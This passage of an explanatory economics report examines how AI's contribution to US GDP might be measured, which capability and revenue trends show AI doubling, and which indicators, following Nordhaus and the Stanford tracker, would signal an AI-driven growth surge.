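Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey, of the Bank of Canada, avoid the problem of scattered categories by starting with the electricity that data centres use:

1. **Electricity to chip-hours.** They take projections of data centres' electricity use, estimate the mix of chips, and work out how long each type could run. If a chip needs one kilowatt, including cooling, a million kilowatt-hours will run such chips for a million hours in total.
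2. **Chip-hours to spending.** They multiply the hours by the rental price of each chip type. At $2 an hour, a million hours would cost $2 million. The result is what it would cost to rent all the chips, even those that companies own.
3. **Spending to "AI GDP".** They assume that half the computing goes into training and research and half into running models for users, which the industry calls inference. They value training at cost and AI services at 1.5 times the cost of computing, to allow for the companies' margins. Then they subtract the electricity and labour that the AI sector buys from the rest of the economy.

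| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spending on AI computing | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| Training and research | 18 | 45 | 110 |
| AI services | 28 | 68 | 164 |
| Electricity and labour | –4 | –11 | –23 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 42 | 102 | 251 |

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145 percent, or a factor of 2.45, a year. Computing capacity grew faster, by about 213 percent a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

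The last step is to adjust for quality. For AI services, Korinek and McKelvey use the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell only about 16-fold, or 94 percent. Dividing nominal growth by the fall in price is the same as multiplying it by 16:

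growth of AI services = 2.45 × 16 ≈ 39-fold a year

For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about 65 percent a year. Each unit of computing therefore achieves about 2.85 times as much as a year earlier:

growth of training = 3.1 × 2.85 ≈ 8.8-fold a year

Services make up 60 percent of the sector's output before inputs are subtracted, and training makes up 40 percent. A simple weighted average comes to about 27-fold:

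0.6 × 39 + 0.4 × 8.8 ≈ 27

Korinek and McKelvey use a more elaborate average and subtract inputs, but get almost the same result. They find that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025.

### Testing the estimate

Taken literally, these growth rates mean that AI output in 2025 would have been worth $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the entire US economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The growth rates are a poor measure of what the AI sector's output is worth. They describe what the sector can do, as *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of the paper, also argues.

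The link between benchmark scores and economic value is the weakest one. Extra speed and power may add little value beyond a certain point, as Conversable Economist notes. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. The next table shows how much the real growth of AI services depends on the price index, with nominal growth held at 145 percent.

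| Yearly fall in the quality-adjusted price | Real growth of AI services |
|---|---|
| None | 145% |
| 30% | 250% |
| 50% | 390% |
| 80% | 1,125% |
| 94% | About 3,800% |

Korinek and McKelvey say that official price indexes rarely show prices falling by even 20 to 30 percent a year. AI services grew very fast under any of these assumptions, but the range is far too wide for a GDP forecast.

The equal split of computing between training and use is also an assumption, based on scattered industry reports, but it has little effect on the dollar total. Nominal AI GDP in 2025 would be about $229 billion if a quarter of computing ran models for users, and about $273 billion if three-quarters did.

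The electricity data are a more serious weakness. They come from projections made in 2024, so the 2025 figure is partly a forecast. Korinek and McKelvey hold the split, the margin and each chip's rental price constant, so nominal growth in their estimate depends almost entirely on electricity use and the mix of chips. A separate worldwide estimate based on chip sales shows spending growing by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage. The $164 billion for AI services includes a value for free use, so it is not a sales figure.

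Korinek and McKelvey estimate that official figures missed at most 2 percentage points of GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Added to normal growth of about 2 percent, the upper bound for 2025 would put true growth at about 6 percent. Growth would be that high only if all the quality gains in AI passed directly into final products. For example, a code generator that produces 16 times as much per dollar would have to contribute 16 times as much to the finished program. They offer no central estimate, and the missed growth could be close to zero.

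Nominal AI GDP is more useful for an early warning because the three-doublings rule applies to a sector's share of spending. The next table extends nominal AI GDP for two more years at 145 percent a year and assumes that the rest of US nominal GDP grows by about 5 percent a year. The last two rows are an illustration, not a forecast.

| Year | Nominal AI GDP | Increase as a share of the previous year's US GDP |
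|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $102 billion | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $251 billion | 0.5% |
| 2026 (illustration) | $614 billion | 1.2% |
| 2027 (illustration) | $1.5 trillion | 2.8% |

An increase of 2.8 percent of GDP is close to the 3 extra points of growth that would stand out in a single year. But some of it would displace other output, so the net contribution would be smaller. Spending on AI computing would also have to reach about $1.3 trillion a year, six times its 2025 level.

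### The mismeasurement debate

Productivity growth slowed over the past two decades while the internet spread, and some economists suspected that GDP statistics were missing the benefits of the new technology. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies, by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) and by Chad Syverson (2017), which both concluded that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown. Mismeasurement also didn't fit the pattern across countries, since productivity slowed even where the missing gains should have been small.

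Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration in growth only if it gets worse. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* describes research that found US consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990 after a new adjustment for quality, compared with 10.3-fold using existing price indexes. That is growth of about 4.2 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent. If statisticians missed about 1.5 points of annual growth in goods for most of the 20th century, missing a similar amount today would not mean that growth had sped up.

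Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasurement of AI does not yet change the headline figures much, but they argue that it could if AI replaces workers. People had only so much time and attention for using better chips and free websites, which limited how much output the statistics could miss. AI that worked without people would not have that limit.

This reply depends on AI replacing workers on a large scale, which has not happened yet. Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI competes with human workers, customers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model. Its price might then fall more slowly, and more of its growth would show up in nominal spending and GDP, perhaps abruptly. The official figures would therefore be most misleading before AI had much effect on the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues,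 2026) finds that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement in US productivity growth probably has older causes.

### Why real GDP is an index

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) shows that a useful new product can lower real GDP growth even with perfect price data, because each product's growth is weighted by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. When quartets account for half of all spending, GDP grows by 3 percent. As people get closer to having all the food they want, their spending shifts to music, as in Baumol's effect, and growth approaches 1 percent. GDP grows more slowly than it would have without quartets, although people have just as much food and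 also have music. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls and ends up lower than if nobody had invented them, although people consume exactly what they would have consumed without the invention.

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, concludes that "real GDP is not a quantity". Two economies could be identical in 1950 and again in 2025, yet have different real growth between those years because inventions arrived in a different order. His colleague Anson Ho objected in an Epoch AI interview that a quantity can depend on the path taken, as work does in physics. The order of inventions would not matter only if everyone had the same unchanging tastes and spent the same share of income on each product however rich they became.

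AI's measured contribution to GDP growth already depends heavily on which year's prices are used to value it. AI GDP was about 0.15 percent of US GDP in 2023 and grew 27-fold in real terms in 2024. At 2023 prices, that increase would add about 3.9 percentage points to US growth. At 2024 prices, which were far lower, it would add only about 0.35 points. BEA's formula averages the two results, which gives about 2 points, the same as Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for 2024.

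New products could also hold down measured growth after AI had automated all work. People might keep shifting their spending to the newest products, which would still be scarce, while older ones became almost free. Trammell thinks this could keep growth moderate for a while even as daily life changed dramatically, but he doubts it would hold growth near today's rate indefinitely. He gives about even odds that growth will peak at no more than ten times its current rate. He accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity over short periods, so his criticism matters more for forecasts several decades ahead than for interpreting the next few years' figures.

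### What statistical agencies have done

BEA could report AI's contribution to GDP separately, without changing GDP itself, by publishing a satellite account, a set of statistics on a part of the economy that cuts across industries. In its existing satellite accounts, the marine economy was 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy was 10.0 percent. To build one for AI, BEA would have to define AI production, estimate AI's share of each relevant product category, and use its industry tables to calculate the contribution to GDP.

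The second step is the hardest. Highfill and colleagues suggest using chip companies' financial reports, data from private firms and figures on jobs such as data scientist. Adding questions to government surveys would give better data, but they expect this to take many years. Meanwhile, BEA (2026) has used its existing industry accounts to follow AI-related industries.

In June 2026 BEA's director, Vipin Arora, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora (2026)). They are meant to cover data-centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. In early August, BEA's *Digital Economy* page listed several working papers on AI but not the promised statistics.

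The international rules for compiling GDP are changing too. The UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) concerns the latest version, which takes more account of digitalisation. An IMF presentation on the update lists AI as a subcategory of computer software. In a consultation on the change, reported by the UN Statistics Division, about two-thirds of respondents rated the visibility of AI as of medium or high relevance. They were more divided on listing AI separately, because several thought it would be difficult to distinguish from other software.

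In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey urge agencies to start building AI accounts now. The last comparable change, counting research and development as investment, took decades from first proposal to adoption.

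## How can we tell whether AI is still doubling, and where it will stop?

In 2026, several measures of AI's usefulness doubled every three to seven months, although revenue growth slowed sharply in the second half of the year. Such measures can reveal that a technology is doubling long before GDP does. They are much worse at showing where the doubling will stop, because a quantity that will eventually level off grows almost exponentially at first.

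| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion (April–June 2026) | $17.0 billion (July–September 2026) | 5.4 months |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $20 billion (end of 2025) | $50 billion (end of September and of November 2026) | 7 months until September, then no growth |
| Length of software tasks AI completes half the time | 3 hours (August 2025) | About 16 hours (early 2026) | 4.3 months since 2023 |
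| Freelance projects AI completes to a professional standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | About 3 months |

### Revenue

AI companies often report an annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is roughly what they would earn in a year at their current pace. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product use, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Such figures can be unreliable. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, but the company's chief financial officer later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month.

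Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It doubled every three to four months in 2024 and 2025, and about every two months in early 2026. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*.

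OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (The Business Times' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025*). It reached $50 billion by the end of September 2026 but was no higher two months later. Hindustan Times attributes the stall largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. One company's stall is weak evidence about total demand for AI, since customers can move to a competitor.

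At their latest rates, the two companies together earn about $118 billion a year, equal to 0.4 percent of US GDP. If all of it were additional US output, doubling it in the next year would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth. Raising the contribution to 8 points would take a little over four more doublings.

The true contribution is smaller, because many customers are abroad and some have cut other spending to pay for AI. But the total leaves out other developers, such as Google, and any benefit to users beyond the price they pay.

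Repeat purchases are better evidence of usefulness than first-time sales. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900 percent in September, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. But firms can spend heavily on a new technology before they know whether it pays.

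### How long a task AI can complete

METR gives AI models software tasks that people have also done, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds for the original ChatGPT model, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated that this length doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023.

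The newest results are very uncertain, because the best models solve nearly all the tasks. METR's range for the length of task Opus 4.6 can complete runs from 5 to 66 hours, so task length could have doubled at a rate anywhere between every six weeks and every eight months since GPT-5.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that completing half the tasks is a low standard and that the graph covers only software. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 4 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other people or AI agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

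METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

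The gap between tests and work is much larger in data from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

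If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, task lengths in real work would be only five doublings behind those in the tests, or less than two years at METR's recent pace. But Naam finds the gap is widening, because task lengths inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the tests implied. If that continues, forecasts based on the METR trend will date any growth surge much too early.

### Whole projects

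The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

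The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November.

The July result may not have been commercially useful. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result cost about $930, while freelancers earned an average of $600 per project. At the November success rate and the same budget, each acceptable result would cost about $360, excluding the cost of finding the failures. AI cannot yet do that checking, since automated judges overstated some models' success rates two- to threefold.

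Part of the improvement came from better models, and part from giving agents larger budgets and a second AI to criticise their work. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and all the necessary files, which employees often have to find themselves.

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026 met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Such partly finished work can save time, but somebody still has to complete it. In a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

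### Time saved at work

Time savings connect these abilities to GDP. A simple calculation gives the effect on the whole economy:

share of all hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours it affects × time saved in those hours

In August 2025, 37 percent of US workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, according to Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. That figure counts a worker who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Suppose AI affected a fifth of these workers' hours and saved a quarter of the time:

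0.37 × 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 1.9 percent of all hours

Output per hour would then be about 1.9 percent higher, if people used the saved time as productively as the rest of their working hours. This is a one-off gain. To add 8 points to growth, AI would have to raise the share of hours saved from 1.9 to about 9 percent within the next year.

The best estimates of time saved come from trials that assign tools at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large improvement over a model released earlier the same year, but the trial was a pilot with only one task and no group working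 without AI.

The online summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that METR found early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19 percent. The two results can't be combined into a trend, because this one compares AI with no AI and the other compares two models.

Workers' own estimates can be far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research. In interviews and informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet METR found that a broad index of the abilities of Anthropic's models had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

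Staff may overestimate their gains, or experiments and computing power may limit how much their faster work achieves. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

Data on whole firms are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but higher demand would have raised it even if nobody had worked faster.

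For the whole economy, the number of working hours affected matters more than a large speed-up in a few jobs. A 1.8-fold speed-up saves 45 percent of the time on a task, and a 12-fold speed-up saves 92 percent. If the affected tasks took up 2 percent of all working hours, these speed-ups would save 0.9 and 1.8 percent of total hours.

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

Growth towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

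x = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here x is the quantity at time t, K is its ceiling, and t₀ is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is:

growth rate of x = r × (1 − x ÷ K)

When x is tiny, the growth rate is almost exactly r, as in exponential growth. The rate is only 5 percent below r at 5 percent of the ceiling, and 50 percent below r at half the ceiling.

Suppose AI revenue is 0.4 percent of GDP and would double every year if it had no ceiling. It would now be growing by about 93 percent a year if its ceiling were 8 percent of GDP, and by about 99 percent if the ceiling were 80 percent. Revenue growth varies too much for anyone to detect that difference. Anthropic's quarterly growth, for example, has just fallen from 144 to 47 percent.

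Yet the two ceilings imply completely different economies. A logistic curve rises fastest at its midpoint, where the yearly increase is about:

largest yearly contribution = r × K ÷ 4

If a technology starts by doubling every year, r is 0.69. A ceiling of 8 percent of today's GDP then gives a peak contribution of 1.4 percentage points, and a ceiling of 80 percent gives 14 points. For a peak contribution of 8 points, the ceiling must be at least 46 percent of GDP if the technology starts by doubling every year, or 23 percent if it starts by doubling every six months. These figures count all AI revenue as additional output, so the true requirement is higher.

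The Remote Labor Index cannot exceed 100 percent, so its score of 41.3 percent can double only once, to 82.6 percent. Even so, its past scores look much like exponential growth. The table shows three curves that all pass through the October 2025 and November 2026 scores.

| Curve | Score implied for July 2026 (actual: 16.1%) | Forecast for March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no ceiling | 15% | 100% |
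| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 18% | 67% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60% | 21% | 53% |

With about 220 projects tested in July, chance could move the score by some 5 points either way, so that result barely distinguishes the curves. The October 2025 score is also uncertain, because it is based on just six successful projects. The forecasts for March, only four months after the latest score, differ by almost half the scale.

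If scores level off near 100 percent, the test will be too easy to measure further progress, and AI's economic effect may still be growing. If they level off near 60 percent, AI probably still can't do some kinds of freelance work.

### What can inform the ceiling

Revenue trends become absurd if we extend them far enough. Anthropic's run rate grew 540-fold in the 28 months to May 2026. Another 540-fold rise would bring it to $25 trillion by September 2028, about four-fifths of current US GDP, and a third such rise would take it far beyond world output. Critics of extrapolation argue that the same is true of any fast-growing company, even a sandwich chain, so we need to explain what drives a trend and what could stop it.

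The two companies' combined revenue would reach $1 trillion after about three more doublings. Customers would hardly pay that much for a minor convenience, so the usual reply to sceptics is that they need a reason why revenue will stop doubling before then. Revenue on that scale would prove that AI was very useful, but it is only about 3 percent of US GDP, so it would not show that AI could raise growth to 10 percent.

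Other evidence can help to narrow the range of possible ceilings.

**The share of work AI could do.** Jones and Tonetti estimate that remote cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP. That is below the 46 percent ceiling required with yearly doubling but above the 23 percent required with six-month doubling. If AI were limited to remote work, it would have to spread very fast to add 8 points to growth even briefly. Cheap AI makes this harder, because it could do a third of the economy's work while earning much less than a third of GDP.

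**Chips and power.** OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts between 2024 and 2025, and its annualised revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, $1 trillion of revenue would need around 95 gigawatts, fifty times OpenAI's 2025 capacity. But the ratio can change. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure expenses were 4.3 times as high. Shortages of chips or power would probably slow growth before they stopped it, since companies could raise prices and reserve computing for the most valuable work.

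**Slower growth as revenue rises.** On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls steadily as the quantity increases. A logistic curve through Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 has a ceiling of about $78 billion a year, 15 percent above its latest revenue. Data from longer periods show no ceiling, because revenue grew faster in those three quarters than in 2025.

The slowdown could also have causes other than demand. Digitec suggests that the supply of computing power may limit Anthropic's growth, which could then speed up again when new data centres open. But Anthropic and its investors seem to expect slower growth. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would total roughly $200 billion over the next four quarters. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports a target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which implies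 a doubling time of about 15 months. Investors have cut their forecasts for the end of 2026 to about $74 billion.

**Spread beyond software.** AI could reach a ceiling in software while barely affecting other work. More than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September came from Claude, so that share cannot double again. The Remote Labor Index is encouraging because it covers 23 fields, many far from programming. It also suggests that METR's trend, which tracks the length of programming tasks AI can complete, is a poor guide to those fields. Programming tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern does not hold on the index. A steady rise in METR's trend would therefore not show when AI will be able to design a building or edit a film.

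## Which economic indicators would reveal an AI growth surge?

If AI began to replace workers on a large scale, more of the economy's income would go to the owners of machines and software, and output per hour would grow much faster. In the United States, capital's share of income has been rising since about 2000, long before today's AI. Growth in output per hour has picked up a little, but only to its average since 1947.

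### Nordhaus's model

Some of the best-known tests for an approaching surge come from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, models an economy in which "information capital", such as computers and software, improves quickly, and every other input counts as labour. Output then grows as follows:

output growth = capital share × (growth in the amount of capital + improvement in its quality) + labour share × growth of labour

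Suppose the amount of capital grows by 5 percent a year, its quality improves by 10 percent a year and labour does not grow. Output then grows by 6 percent a year if capital's share of income is 40 percent, and by 12 percent if it is 80 percent.

As computers improve, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines whether capital's share of income rises or falls. If the elasticity is below one, scarce labour limits how much better computers can raise output, so capital's share falls towards zero and growth slows to the growth rate of labour. If it is above one, firms use so much more of the improving capital that its share climbs towards 100 percent. Faster growth then funds more capital, which raises growth again.

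Nordhaus simulated an AI growth surge with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth took off after about 70 years. It passed 20 percent a year, his threshold for a "singularity", when capital's share of income passed 80 percent. Workers' share shrank, but their wages grew by 200 percent a year in year 80.

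Growth of 10 percent comes much earlier. The table repeats his simulation with a starting capital share of 30 percent and no depreciation.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 43% | 6.5% |
| 40 | 59% | 10.5% |
| 60 | 77% | 19.5% |

Growth reaches 10 percent when capital's share is just under 60 percent, a little more than 20 years before it reaches 20 percent.

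### The six tests

Nordhaus derived tests from the model and applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| What to measure | Sign of an approaching surge | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | Too close to one to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
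| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising, although the share of computers had fallen | Positive |
| Productivity in industries outside information technology | Rising | No broad rise | Negative |

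The last test is whether official figures leave out gains from computers. If statisticians missed improvements in computers, those improvements would show up as productivity growth in the industries that buy computers.

Both positive results were weak. At its recent pace, capital's share would not reach 80 percent until about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus also warned that housing or measurement errors might explain much of the rise in capital's share.

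He also looked at whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fell fastest, which would speed up total growth. Across 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012, their spending shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), reached the same conclusion. Its opening, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion "tentative" and says the tests can give early warning. According to an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, five of seven tests failed and the other two put the singularity a century or more away. Two of the signs it lists, much cheaper capital goods and faster wage growth, were not among the draft's six tests.

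### Why a straight line can mislead

Nordhaus calls projecting these trends a "primitive exercise". In the simulation above, growth rises from 4.3 to 6.5 percent in the first 20 years. A straight line through those two figures would reach 20 percent after about 140 years, but simulated growth reaches it after about 60. Capital's share is better to project because it rises at a fairly steady pace. A line through its first 20 years reaches 77 percent only about ten years later than the simulation does.

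The latest figures barely change Nordhaus's date. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts labour's share of US nonfarm business output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47 percent for capital. If capital's share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, it would reach 60 percent in about 2054 and 80 percent in about 2097.

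But that projection assumes that machines will go on replacing workers no more easily than before. In his model, the yearly change is:

rise in capital share ≈ share × (1 − share) × (σ − 1) ÷ σ × growth of effective capital relative to labour

σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and effective capital is capital adjusted for quality. The next table assumes that the share starts at 47 percent and that effective capital grows by 10 percent a year relative to labour.

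| Elasticity (σ) | First-year rise in capital's share | Years to reach 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 points | 58 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 points | 26 |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 11 |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 7 |

People who expect a surge think AI will raise the elasticity, because it could do whole jobs that earlier software only helped with. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none. Data from 2000 to 2015 could not have revealed a later rise in the elasticity.

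Measuring the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour might not reveal a coming growth surge. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so at any moment capital and labour are too, and an economist who measured the elasticity early on could find it well below one. But production generates data, which make machines better at each task until they can replace people at all of them. Growth then runs away if the economy also keeps building more capital. This result depends on data continuing to improve machines at every task, which is disputed.

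A participant in the online discussion objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-run data and a model with strong assumptions about technology. Another participant considered Nordhaus's tests real evidence against an early singularity, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. The second view also seems right for 10 percent growth, because the tests showed that no surge was under way in 2015 but were much weaker evidence about 2035.

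### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's approach with 12 indicators. It keeps three of his tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The researchers dropped the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. They also dropped uncounted productivity gains because they lacked regular data, but they plan to add a measure later.

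They left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. It may rise at first, if firms fill data centres with equipment before output grows much, but it should fall once machines do most of the work and each unit of capital produces more. Nordhaus's own equations support this objection. When capital does all the work, output is proportional to the amount of capital times its quality, so the amount of capital falls relative to output as quality improves.

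The researchers added growth in output, labour productivity, energy use and electricity generation. They also added the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds, which should rise if people expect to be much richer, and two measures of how much income goes to capital along a whole supply chain.

One test of each indicator starts by fitting a trend with persistent random variation to data up to 2019, usually beginning in 1997. The fitted model is used to simulate many possible paths for later years, and the latest one-year average is compared with them. An average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one from the 80th to the 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th counts as evidence against a transformation.

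The simulated paths centre on the trend's level in 2010, so an indicator can score highly even if its trend hasn't changed recently. If a share was 40 percent in 2010 and kept rising by 0.3 points a year, it would now be almost 5 points above the centre of those paths. The researchers chose this because they regard a lasting trend as evidence in itself.

| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
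| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rate; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
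| Contradictory | None |

If the 12 indicators were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would produce about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones on average. The actual counts are higher, at two strong and four mild, but the indicators overlap. For example, three of the six positive results measure information capital or research. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

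Both strong results continue trends that are older than current AI, and Nordhaus found similar ones in 2017. Newer data extend the rise in capital's share. Labour's share of business output fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter to 53.0 percent in the third, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Quartz, 2026). That fall is about three times as fast as Nordhaus projected, but half a year is too short to establish a new trend. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a measure that covers the whole economy, and on that measure 2026 is likely to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

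### Are machines making machines?

A factory can have a high capital share even when its suppliers use a lot of human labour. The Stanford researchers therefore calculate a "network-adjusted private capital share", the part of each dollar spent on a product that eventually goes to capital rather than labour, counting every stage of the supply chain.

Suppose a company sells a robot for $100. It pays $20 in wages, $30 to the owners of its factory and machines, and $50 for parts. The parts supplier pays $40 in wages and $10 to its own owners. Capital receives 60 percent of the income earned at the robot factory, but only 40 percent of the robot's price, which is its network-adjusted share. If the factory replaced all its workers with machines, capital would receive all the income earned there. Its network-adjusted share would rise only to 60 percent, because $40 of the robot's price would still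 go to wages at the parts supplier.

With a fixed number of workers, doubling the machines raises output by 32 percent if the share is 40 percent, by 74 percent if it is 80 percent, and by 100 percent only if it is 100 percent. At a share of 100 percent, machines could make more machines without paid labour at any stage, and the diminishing returns described earlier would disappear.

Such a loop could begin in one industry while people still did most of the work elsewhere. That makes the measure more specific than capital's share of all income, which can rise because of housing or higher profits. It is also the closest test of the argument that an economy could build its own workers.

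In July the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. Both readings are evidence against a loop forming in the United States so far, but they have limits. A chip shortage could raise the share by raising profits, without any new automation. Industries such as oil and property can have high shares without making machines. And because Taiwan makes much of the equipment that AI runs on, part of a loop could develop outside the United States.

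### US growth in 2026

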